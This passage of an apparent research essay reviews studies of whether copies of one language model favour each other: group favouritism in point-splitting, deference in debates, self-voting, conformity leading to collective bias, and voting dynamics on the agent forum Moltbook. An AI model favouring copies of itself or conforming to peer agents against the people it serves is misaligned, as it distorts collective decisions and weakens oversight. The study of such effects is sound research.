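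In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) argues that labels alone have little effect once favouring somebody means giving something up. (She is not the Chen of Chen, Wei and colleagues, who worked on maths problems.) Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. All eight ran on the same model, so a shared model could not explain any favouritism between the groups.

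The agents spent ten rounds dividing points between one peer from their own group and one from the other group. Chen then tested them in separate decisions, each with ten points to divide. In one version the agent had to give all the points away, and in the other it could keep some. Chen measured favouritism as the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group, which ranges from −10 to 10.

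To find out what agents learn from watching others, Chen also replaced the ten rounds with invented records. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table gives some of the results. The last three columns come from decisions in which the agent could keep points and saw its peers' names but not their groups.

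| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | After seeing groups favour themselves | After seeing equal splits | After seeing own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
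| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all its points to its own group when it could not keep any, but the group label's effect shrank to about two points when it could. After seeing its own group favour the other group, it favoured the other group too. Chen attributes this reversal to agents conforming to what they have seen their group do. A fixed loyalty to the group would not easily explain it.

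The free version is the closer match to a forum, because a voter gives up nothing by upvoting. The match is still imperfect, because the agents had to give ten points to somebody, whereas a forum agent can upvote both posts or neither. The free version is also sensitive to wording. Deleting a sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter.

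Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are much newer than the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, and a label alone had almost no effect on them. But the invented records still changed how Astra and Sonnet divided their points, by more than five points in either direction. Agents that have watched copies upvote each other might start doing the same if they can tell which peers are copies. When Chen hid the group labels and renamed the peers, favouritism dropped to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

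Dividing points is more like voting than changing one's mind, though, so Chen's experiments show whom agents reward but not whose answers they would adopt.

### An agent's earlier answer and a copy's

Labels have the most influence in the experiments above, and in most of them what the peers write has little effect. In a multi-agent debate, the peers are running models that give their reasons. They each answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again.

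Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of one model. Each agent saw its own previous answer, introduced as its most recent opinion, followed by one copy's answer, introduced as another agent's opinion. For cases where the two answers differed, the researchers call the probability that the agent switched to the copy's answer *conformity* and the probability that it kept its own *obstinacy*.

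An agent might switch because it finds the other answer more plausible or because it gives extra weight to peers. To separate these, Choi and colleagues model the agent as holding a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added can depend on who gave the answer. The agent then picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total belief. The difference between conformity and obstinacy is

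Δ = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *A*

Here *a*ₚ and *a*ₛ are the agent's initial beliefs in the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the amounts added for a peer and for itself, and *A* is the total belief after reading.

Suppose an agent starts with 4 units of belief in its own answer, 3 in the copy's and 1 in a third option. It adds 1 unit for its own answer and 3 for the copy's. The beliefs are now 5, 6 and 1, so it adopts the copy's answer with probability 6/12 and keeps its own with probability 5/12. If it had added 2 units for each, these probabilities would have been swapped. The extra weight for peers has changed Δ from −1/12 to +1/12.

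To remove this extra weight, the researchers deleted the attribution. The agent saw two numbered opinions in random order, with nothing to show that one was its own. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for the medical questions in MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K.

| Model and questions | Took the copy's answer | Kept its own | Took the copy's, no attribution | Kept its own, no attribution |
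|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medicine | 80.0 | 19.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 70.9 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medicine | 61.8 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23.3 | 53.5 | 30.2 | 45.9 |

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, agents were more likely to choose the copy's answer when they were told who had given each answer. Both exceptions were with Mistral 7B. When Qwen2.5 32B had this information, it took the copy's answer four times as often as it kept its own. Without the information, it chose the two almost equally often.

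This deference often did harm. When answers appeared without attribution, Qwen2.5 32B switched from a correct medical answer to a copy's wrong one 64 per cent less often, but corrected its own mistakes only 15 per cent less often.

Deleting the attribution also changed the order of the answers. The original prompt always listed the agent's own answer first, and models often favour an option because of its position. If these models tend to pick the last answer they read, that tendency explains some of their apparent deference to peers. A version that randomised the order but kept the attribution would separate the effect of position from the effect of attribution.

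The remaining gaps in the last two columns roughly indicate how much chance affects the figures. Without attribution, an agent should on average choose each answer equally often, because both come from copies of one model. Llama still kept its own medical answer 15.7 points more often than it adopted the copy's. Some of the effects that Choi and colleagues report are below 10 points and could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the effects of 26 to 58 points for the two Qwen models on the medical and other non-maths questions.

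This deference increases agreement among copies, but it counts as conformity rather than favour for copies. The prompt never identified the peer's model, and no debate compared a copy's answer with one from a different model. The deference adds nothing to the amplification, because an agent that defers to any peer would also defer on the twin forum.

When the researchers gave the five agents different personas (an assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer), the effect of attribution on medical questions also fell, from 58.4 to 39.0 points for Qwen2.5 32B and from 20.0 to 12.2 points for GPT-OSS 20B.

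### Votes on proposed rules

Of these experiments, a law-making game is the most similar to the forum. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave agents a legal dilemma about AI and had them write rules to deal with it. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent earned ten points if its proposal won and five if the vote was tied. The agents could see all earlier proposals, arguments and votes.

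Some groups consisted of five copies of one model, and others of ten agents running on ten different models. In the mixed groups, agents voted for their own proposals between 3 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Self-voting was much more common in the one-model groups, where it reached 87 per cent for Llama 2 and 74 per cent for Qwen3. Agents voting at random would also choose themselves more often in the smaller groups, 20 per cent of the time rather than 10, but that difference is far too small to explain the figures for Llama 2 and Qwen3.

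Hota and Jokinen also report that copies endorsed each other more densely, but the difference comes from group size and isn't evidence that copies support each other. They count each vote as a link between two agents and divide the number of links by the number possible. The density was 0.25 in the one-model groups and 0.11 in the mixed ones. With one vote per agent, five agents always produce 5 of 20 possible links, which is 0.25, and ten agents always produce 10 of 90, which is 0.11, whoever they vote for.

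The higher rate of returned votes, 0.45 against 0.16, looks more informative, but group size explains part of this difference too, because agents voting at random would return about twice as many votes in the smaller groups. If an agent that votes for itself twice counts as returning its own vote, self-voting would explain more of the difference.

Hota and Jokinen describe the one-model groups but don't test them for statistical significance, because five copies of a model don't provide five separate pieces of evidence about how agents differ. The copies in a group also read each other's arguments, so their votes influence each other. Each model played each of the four dilemmas only once in a one-model group, so there are only four games per model to compare.

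Even a firmly established rise in self-voting would be weak evidence that copies favour each other. An agent had its own proposal in its stored record of the game and earned points if that proposal won, so it had a reason to vote for it without liking the style or recognizing the author. Self-voting also divides a group. If five copies each vote for their own proposal, they tie and no rule passes, whereas a general preference for copies' proposals could give one rule all five votes.

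Neither kind of group let an agent choose between a copy's proposal and another model's, because all of an agent's peers were copies in the one-model groups and none were in the mixed groups. A group of ten agents with two copies of each of five models would have allowed that choice. Del Giudice and colleagues ran elections in which agents could choose between copies and other models, but the candidates had no proposals for the voters to judge.

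## Agreement among copies that needs no self-preference

To measure how much copies inflate their agreement, we need to know how much they would agree anyway. In an invented example, 100 copies of one model read the rule about sources without seeing another agent's opinion or a vote count. Each endorses the rule with probability 0.8, so about 80 endorse it. If favouring their own model's writing raises the probability to 0.83, about 83 endorse it, and the favouritism explains three of those endorsements.

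An observer who expected unbiased agents to split evenly would predict 50 endorsements and attribute the other 33 to favouritism. Even with the correct baseline of 80, nobody could detect the three extra endorsements in a single count. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 100 copies without any favouritism would produce 83 or more endorsements about a quarter of the time.

Asking each copy in private would give the observer the 80, which is the right baseline only if the copies never read each other. On the twin forum, agents can't favour their own model, but they still see posts and vote counts, and *V*₀ is the total after this interaction. Interaction can move a group of copies far from what each would say in private.

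### Settling on a letter

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies play a naming game, in which players try to pick the same name without consulting each other. Each population had 24 agents running on one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. In each game, two agents drawn at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five games in its instructions, with both players' letters and the points, but wasn't told who the other player was or that a wider population existed.

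With all four models, the populations settled on a single letter, all but Llama 2 by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus. Favour for copies can't explain this, because nothing identified the other player's model and a single letter has no style. The agents mostly repeated what had worked. In a version with two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent whose first letter had matched used it again 99.4 per cent of the time, and one whose first letter hadn't matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

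Some letters won much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which reflects a shared prior, since single agents overwhelmingly chose A in their first game. With ten letters that didn't include A, single Claude and Llama 2 agents had no detectable preference, yet their populations still favoured particular letters. Some of that unevenness could be luck, because there were ten possible winners and only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2.

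The two-letter version is better evidence. Across 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents picked M 48.7 per cent of the time in their second game and 56.3 per cent in their third. M's lead grew in later games because agents met M more often in successful games.

The lead came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.848. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q with probability 0.451. The two probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

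Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias, which is true of an agent that hasn't played yet. But every copy reacted to certain histories in the same lopsided way, which a test of first choices couldn't detect. A private poll on the forum has the same weakness, because copies might be evenly divided about a rule when they first read it and still share a tendency to adopt it after seeing a particular sequence of replies.

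Agents that always make the same choice can also change a convention that a population has already settled on. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the losing letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population before everyone else switched.

### More copies, fewer surprises

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to test how the number of copies affects the result. Agents chose between two words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers five games can be in any of 1,365 memory states. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly.

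GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often its populations settled on "African".

| Number of copies | Settled on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 72.0 |
| 100 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

A coincidence in the first few games can decide the outcome in a group of three, but such coincidences largely cancel out in a group of a thousand, leaving the slight bias in how every copy responds to its history. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 copies, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A few large Llama populations never reached consensus.

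A group can also settle on an option that its members don't prefer individually. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same initial preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

So if an experimenter reran the forum of nine hundred copies many times and it adopted the same rule every time, that wouldn't be evidence that the copies favour each other's writing, even if private polls found them evenly split. The comparison with Flint and colleagues' game is limited, because the game rewarded agents for matching and let any agent meet any other. A forum usually doesn't reward matching, and its sorting rules determine who reads whom.

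### Following the majority without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the reward for matching. They randomly gave each of 50 copies one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others with their current opinions, then chose its opinion again. The opinions were random letters because words such as "yes" and "no" carry associations, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. The list had no group labels, which can change how readily a model conforms.

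After an average of ten updates per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had reached unanimity in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached it. For nearly every model, one formula described how an agent chose:

*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *P* is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and *m* is the share of the group that holds it minus the share that holds the other. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call *β* the majority force. If *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random, regardless of the others' opinions.

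Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. An agent with a *β* of 1 chooses that opinion with probability 0.60, and an agent with a *β* of 3 chooses it with probability 0.77. Once 45 agents hold it, the probability for an agent with a *β* of 3 rises to 0.99, so a small early lead can grow into unanimity.

A group with a *β* below 1 never forms a lasting majority. To reach unanimity quickly, a group needs a *β* above roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, *β* falls as the group grows. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimate that unanimity becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally had higher limits, so current models might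 well reach unanimity in larger groups, though these experiments didn't test them.

This seems to contradict Flint and colleagues, who found that larger groups were more predictable. They point out that their agents learn only from the partners they meet, while the agents in the majority experiments see everybody's opinion. Forum agents are in between, because they read a few posts and may also see a vote total from hundreds of others. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of how far nine hundred copies would agree on a forum.

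### When the majority and the prior disagree

Random letters leave little room for a prior. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, on subjects such as social justice and the environment. They added a term *h* for the model's own lean:

*P* = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

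Suppose only 5 of 50 copies support an option, so *m* is −0.8, and *β* is 2. If the model leans slightly towards the option, with an *h* of 0.2, a copy chooses it with probability 0.08 and the majority against it persists. If *h* is 1, the probability is 0.69 and the majority collapses. The theoretical boundary between these outcomes is an *h* of about 0.27. Below that value, a large enough majority against the option can persist even though every copy leans towards it.

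Gemma 3 27B was below the boundary on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs. When its copies started out evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When about nine tenths started with the second, almost every run ended with the second. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma's copies preferred renewable energy so strongly that the group chose it from any starting point. Llama 3.1 8B returned to its preferred side even on the gender question.

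If copies conform to earlier votes, two forums of identical copies could adopt opposite norms because their first votes happened to differ. Conformity alone could also lead a forum to adopt a norm that most of its copies dislike, though an observer who discovered that dislike in a private poll might suspect that the copies had favoured the norm's author.

A majority can also persist after the agents that created it leave. In one run on the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept its new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The paper describes the numbers needed to tip a group as small, but 35 is a lot to add to a group of 50. Still, a forum's first few dozen accounts could easily be that large a share of its early membership.

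### Separating the prior from influence

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure how much of a consensus comes from influence at all. Copies of a small model filled a square grid, and each held the state "yes" or "no". When an agent's turn came, it read the states of its four neighbours and replied with the state it would like to have. De Nobili then fitted this equation to the replies:

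log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = 2(*h* + *Jk*)

*P* is the probability of replying "yes", and *k* is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours. As before, *h* is the model's own lean and *J* is the influence of each neighbour.

For Llama 3.1 8B with the least randomness in its replies, *h* was about 2.8 and *J* about 0.35. At these values, a copy with four "yes" neighbours would answer "yes" almost every time, and a copy with four "no" neighbours would still answer "yes" 94 per cent of the time. Phi-4 mini had a *J* of about zero, and Mistral 7B stayed almost entirely on "yes" however random its replies were. De Nobili calls this "consensus by shared preference".

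Llama's lean, *h*, is 8 times *J*, the influence of a single neighbour. But four neighbours that agree have a combined influence of 1.4, half the lean, and a forum agent may see hundreds of votes. A more basic problem is that the agents had no question to answer. Much of the measured lean is probably a preference for the word "yes". De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had used random letters to avoid this. De Nobili found that rewording the prompt could dramatically change the balance between lean and influence.

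Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had agents write to each other, which is closer to what happens on a forum. In each run, 30 copies of one model (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3) discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each agent started with an assigned stance, read a random sample of posts from the agents it was connected to, and wrote its own post. A program scored every post from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support).

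The researchers then looked for a formula that would predict an agent's next score. Their fullest version can be written as

next = *a* · current + *n* · neighbours + *s* · start + *w* · *b*

The first three terms use the agent's current opinion, a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, and its starting stance. The last term pulls every agent towards *b*, an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. The four weights add up to 1. Here are some of the fitted values.

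| Model and topic | Current (*a*) | Neighbours (*n*) | Start (*s*) | Pull towards *b* (*w*) | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.669 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.667 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.261 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.607 | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.662 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.599 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.57 |

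If a Llama agent started the gun control discussion at −0.5, and it and all its neighbours are now at −0.5, the formula predicts that its next post will score about −0.11. That is most of the way to neutral, although none of its neighbours disagree with it. If all 30 copies move this way, they converge on an opinion without persuading each other.

Including the pull towards *b* reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and by 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. Gemma's reductions were mostly in between, but its error rose slightly on climate change. These figures don't show how much of the change in opinion the model's bias caused, because the added term absorbs anything that moves all the agents the same way. That could include the wording of the prompts or a fault in the scoring program. The fit might also have been different if the prompts hadn't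 kept reminding agents of their assigned stance.

Probine and colleagues also tested homophily, a tendency to give more weight to similar peers. Adding it to the formula changed the prediction error by at most a few per cent, and made no measurable difference once the formula included the pull towards *b*. This result is not evidence against self-preference, because "similar" here means having a similar opinion, and every peer in a run was a copy, so the agents could not favour copies over other models.

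Any favour for familiar writing would instead be included in the neighbours' weight, along with ordinary conformity. For Llama, that weight was below 0.04 on all three topics, so favour could have changed its opinions very little. Qwen's weight on vaccines was 0.172, so favour could have had a larger effect there. These weights don't limit how much favour might affect votes, because the agents didn't vote, and an agent can upvote a post without changing its mind.

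The balance between prior and influence clearly varies, even within one model. Llama 3.1 mostly ignored its peers in the grid and in these discussions, but in the naming game, where it earned points for matching, it nearly always copied its partner after a mismatch.

### Patterns that copies would produce anyway

Copies of a model can vote heavily for one option, agree unanimously, suddenly shift to one side, or follow a norm that most of them reject in private, all without self-preference. These patterns are evidence of self-preference only if the observer also knows what the same copies would do without it.

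If agreement fell after some of the copies were replaced with other models, that would not show that the copies favoured each other's writing, because we would expect a fall anyway. Other models bring different priors, and some of them follow majorities less. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) explains biased agreement in debates through individual bias and conformity, and finds that mixing different kinds of agent makes a group less likely to lock into a biased decision.

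Even if agents upvote their own model's posts more than other posts, they may not be favouring their own model's writing. Suppose a forum hides all model names and has equal numbers of Qwen and Llama agents. Each Qwen agent approves of a rule about sources with probability 0.8 and a rule about brevity with probability 0.4, and for Llama agents the figures are reversed. Agents post the rule that their model prefers. Qwen agents will then upvote 80 per cent of posts by other copies of Qwen and 40 per cent of posts by Llama, and Llama agents will do the reverse. The voting record would look like strong favouritism on both sides. Yet if a Llama agent posted the rule about sources, Qwen agents would upvote it 80 per cent of the time, because they are voting for the rule.

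## How votes and ranking could enlarge a small preference, and what Moltbook shows

On a forum that shows popular posts to more readers, a few extra votes can bring in further votes. An example with invented numbers shows how large a lead a small preference could produce this way, and what the size of the lead depends on.

### Two rules over ten rounds

Suppose a forum has 100 agents, of which 60 run on model A and 40 on model B. An A agent posts one rule and a B agent posts another, and the posts are equally good. An agent that reads a post upvotes it with probability 0.10, or 0.12 if a copy of its own model wrote it. If all 100 agents read both posts, the expected votes are:

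- for A's post, 60 × 0.12 + 40 × 0.10 = 11.2
- for B's post, 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.12 = 10.8

Without the preference, each post would get 10 votes on average. With it, A's post would average 1.037 times as many votes as B's (11.2 ÷ 10.8). Nobody could detect this difference from one pair of posts, because chance typically moves each total by about three votes. B's post would be ahead about 42 per cent of the time.

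Now suppose that in each round the forum divides 200 views between the two rules in proportion to the votes each won in the previous round. In the second round, A's rule gets 1.037 times as many views as B's, and each view is again 1.037 times as likely to produce a vote, so A's rule wins 1.037² times as many votes. By the tenth round the vote ratio is 1.037¹⁰, or about 1.44, and A's rule wins 59 per cent of the votes, up from 51 per cent in the first round.

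If *p* is the share of agents on model A, *b* is the ordinary probability of an upvote and *d* is the extra probability for a copy's post, the ratio in round *n* is

*R* = [(*b* + *dp*) / (*b* + *d*(1 − *p*))]ⁿ

With equal numbers of A and B agents, the two preferences cancel and *R* stays at 1. With 90 A agents and 10 B agents, *R* starts at 1.16 and reaches 4.3 by the tenth round.

The lead's growth also depends heavily on how the forum sorts its posts. If the forum allocates views according to each rule's running vote total instead of its latest votes, the lead grows much more slowly, because the early rounds, when the rules were almost level, still count. The table compares the two sorting methods, including two cases in which every agent runs on A.

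| Agents | Expected votes, first round | Ratio, first round | Ratio, tenth round, views follow latest votes | Ratio, tenth round, views follow running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on A, 40 on B | 11.2 and 10.8 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 90 on A, 10 on B | 11.8 and 10.2 | 1.16 | 4.29 | 1.74 |
| 100 on A, posts equally familiar | 12 and 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 on A, one post more familiar | 12 and 10 | 1.20 | 6.19 | 2.00 |

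### When every agent runs on the same model

If all 100 agents run on A, every post gets 12 votes on average instead of 10. The amplification adds two votes, a sixth of the total, but gives no rule an advantage over any other. Comparing posts on that forum couldn't reveal the extra votes, because every post has them.

A rule can spread because the agents who post it happen to sound more like the model than other agents do. In the persona experiments, the default assistant said it had written a librarian's summaries but not a pirate's, although the same model wrote both. If upvotes follow the same pattern, a librarian's post would get 12 votes on average and a pirate's would get 10. That ratio of 1.2 would grow to about 6.2 by the tenth round. The lead is much larger than on the mixed forum, where the B agents' preference offsets part of the A agents'.

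The extra two points of probability are a guess. When researchers compared answers of equal quality, many models showed no preference for their own, and none of those tests counted upvotes. If the extra probability were half a point instead of two, the 6.2 would fall to 1.6.

### What the numbers leave out

An agent can normally upvote a post only once. Over ten rounds on the 60–40 forum, A's rule would get about 121 votes from 100 agents, more than a single post could receive. The ten-round calculation therefore applies only if new agents keep arriving or new posts keep restating the rule. For one post with a fixed set of readers, ranking might not change the final result. If all 100 agents eventually read both posts, the expected totals are 11.2 and 10.8, regardless of reading order.

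The example divides views smoothly, but an agent on a busy forum may read only the first few posts on the page. A post just below those gets almost no readers, so a single vote can greatly change how many agents see it. That vote is more likely to come from luck than from preference. In the first round on the 60–40 forum, chance moves each total by about three votes, while the preference puts A's post ahead by 0.4. Ranking by votes enlarges a lead whether it comes from luck or favour.

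The example also assumes that the posts' style stays fixed. If agents saw that librarian-like posts do well and began to write that way, all posts would become equally familiar and the ratio would fall back to 1. The example further assumes that agents ignore the visible tally, but real agents may conform to it and add votes to whichever rule is ahead.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook is the largest real forum on which anyone could look for these effects. It imitates Reddit, and agents can post, comment, upvote and downvote in topic communities called submolts. People are only supposed to watch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, report over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February 2026, but most have left no visible trace. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, collected the site's public activity from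 its first available post on 28 January to 31 July. They found 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented, of which only 45,507 had commented.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can register an agent on Moltbook by pointing it at a public file of instructions. The agent's owner typically writes a persona prompt for it, and different owners use different models. Moltbook therefore has the mixed population that most laboratory studies lack.

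*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents connect to Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent continuously on its owner's machine. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Whoever edits the checklist and the site's other instruction files can change the behaviour of much of the agent population. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96.

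Shared instructions give agents another reason to act alike, even if they run on different models. One submolt, m/general, holds 63.4 per cent of all posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that every posting example in 41 saved copies of the instruction files names m/general, and that agents minting digital tokens filled it with automated posts. The concentration therefore need not mean that agents followed each other there.

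People interfere too, though how much is unclear. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report of a security hole, which also implied that Moltbook had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. Goyal and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) for the finding that only a minority of active agents are autonomous, and Feng and colleagues cite it as showing that people started many of the site's viral episodes.

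Zerhoudi and colleagues are more confident that nobody controls large groups of accounts. Moltbook links agents to their owners' X accounts, and only eight of the 106,916 X accounts had more than one agent. But 71.1 per cent of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and their median number of followers was zero. Hundreds of throwaway accounts created by one person would look the same. Price and colleagues found signs of coordination, including 413 posts with an identical title promoting one persona, and a tight cluster of accounts that all advertised the same cryptocurrency. If an operator's accounts also upvote each other, their votes could be mistaken for copies favouring each other's writing.

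Companies have an interest in the site as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention Meta as an investor that has paid attention to it.

### Who gets the votes

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member has nearly everything. If one account out of 100 had all the votes, the coefficient would be 0.99.

Price and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient for accounts active in Moltbook's first twelve days. It was 0.601 for posts written, 0.926 for comments and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1 per cent of accounts received 97.0 per cent of the upvotes. Leaving out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes lowers the coefficient for upvotes to 0.837. Price and colleagues conclude that a tiny elite drives most of the concentration, though upvotes remain very unequal among the other accounts.

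Ranking by votes could produce this pattern by enlarging small early leads. The same pattern would appear if posts differed greatly in quality, if people promoted a few posts elsewhere, or if somebody inflated the counts.

The upvote counts are doubtful. Price and colleagues report a post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues covered the same days plus another month, but the highest count they found was 7,858. Either their crawl missed the most popular early posts, or Moltbook later changed or removed those counts. The figures for karma, an agent's accumulated score, also disagree. The highest is about 235,000 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and over 14.6 million in Feng and colleagues' data. Upvotes per agent are still very unequal in Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl, with an inequality coefficient of 0.901 in the text and 0.931 in a figure caption.

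In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 53.9 per cent of posts and 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes, and the average post had 2.4. These figures can't replace the invented probability of 0.10, because the published data don't include how many agents read each post.

Votes may be scarce partly because of the checklist. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's instructions long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but not as a step in the checklist. Around 1 March, a new version told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, which the researchers take as evidence that agents follow the checklist and ignore advice elsewhere. This evidence is weak, because the share of *posts* with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent over the same period, and only four days of data follow the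 change. The drop in new agents' activity after the February limits supports their general point better.

If agents do vote mainly because of an instruction, its wording could affect how much a preference for familiar writing influences their votes. Unlike an agent told to upvote every post, one told to upvote posts it enjoys has to judge them, and that preference could influence its judgement.

### Whether early votes bring later ones

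Preferential attachment means that whatever already has the most attention gains more of it. The invented example assumes a strong form, in which a rule with twice the votes gets twice the views.

Price and colleagues looked for preferential attachment by dividing accounts into quarters by the date of their first post. The earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes per account and the latest 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1, so a few famous accounts don't explain the whole gap. But early accounts had more time to collect votes, and the study didn't correct for this. They also had fewer competitors and may have had more skilled owners. Price and colleagues therefore describe the result only as "consistent with" preferential attachment.

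In the longer crawl, a post's number of upvotes correlates at 0.317 with its number of comments and at only 0.063 with its length in words. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a loop in which upvotes lift a post in the feed, the higher position attracts comments, and the comments lead to more upvotes. But a post that agents find interesting would attract both upvotes and comments without any loop, so the correlation doesn't show that the loop exists.

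An experiment could test whether early upvotes attract later ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one by Muchnik and colleagues (2013), who gave some contributions on a human platform an upvote at random. A single upvote made later upvotes 32 per cent more likely. None of these Moltbook studies includes such an experiment.

If early leads kept growing, some accounts should stay at the top. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this by building a network for each day that linked every commenter to the agent it had replied to. (This is Ming Li's group, not Lingyao Li's, whose paper gave the count of registered agents.) They scored agents with PageRank, which gives a high score to an agent that receives comments from other high-scoring agents. The top few agents' share of the total score dropped sharply after the first days and stayed low, and different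 agents stood out on different days.

This counts against lasting leaders but not against a lead that grows over a few hours, which is all a single post needs. The test also used comments rather than votes, and the two can differ widely. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one post with thousands of comments and two upvotes.

The example's other requirement, a steady supply of new readers, fits Moltbook fairly well. Price and colleagues found that the median account was visibly active for only 2.48 minutes, from its first post or comment to its last. But an agent that leaves within minutes can't adopt a rule for long, even if it upvotes the post.

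### Whether agents follow what wins votes

A rule becomes a norm only if votes and exposure change what agents do. Li and colleagues ran two tests for this effect and found no evidence of it in either.

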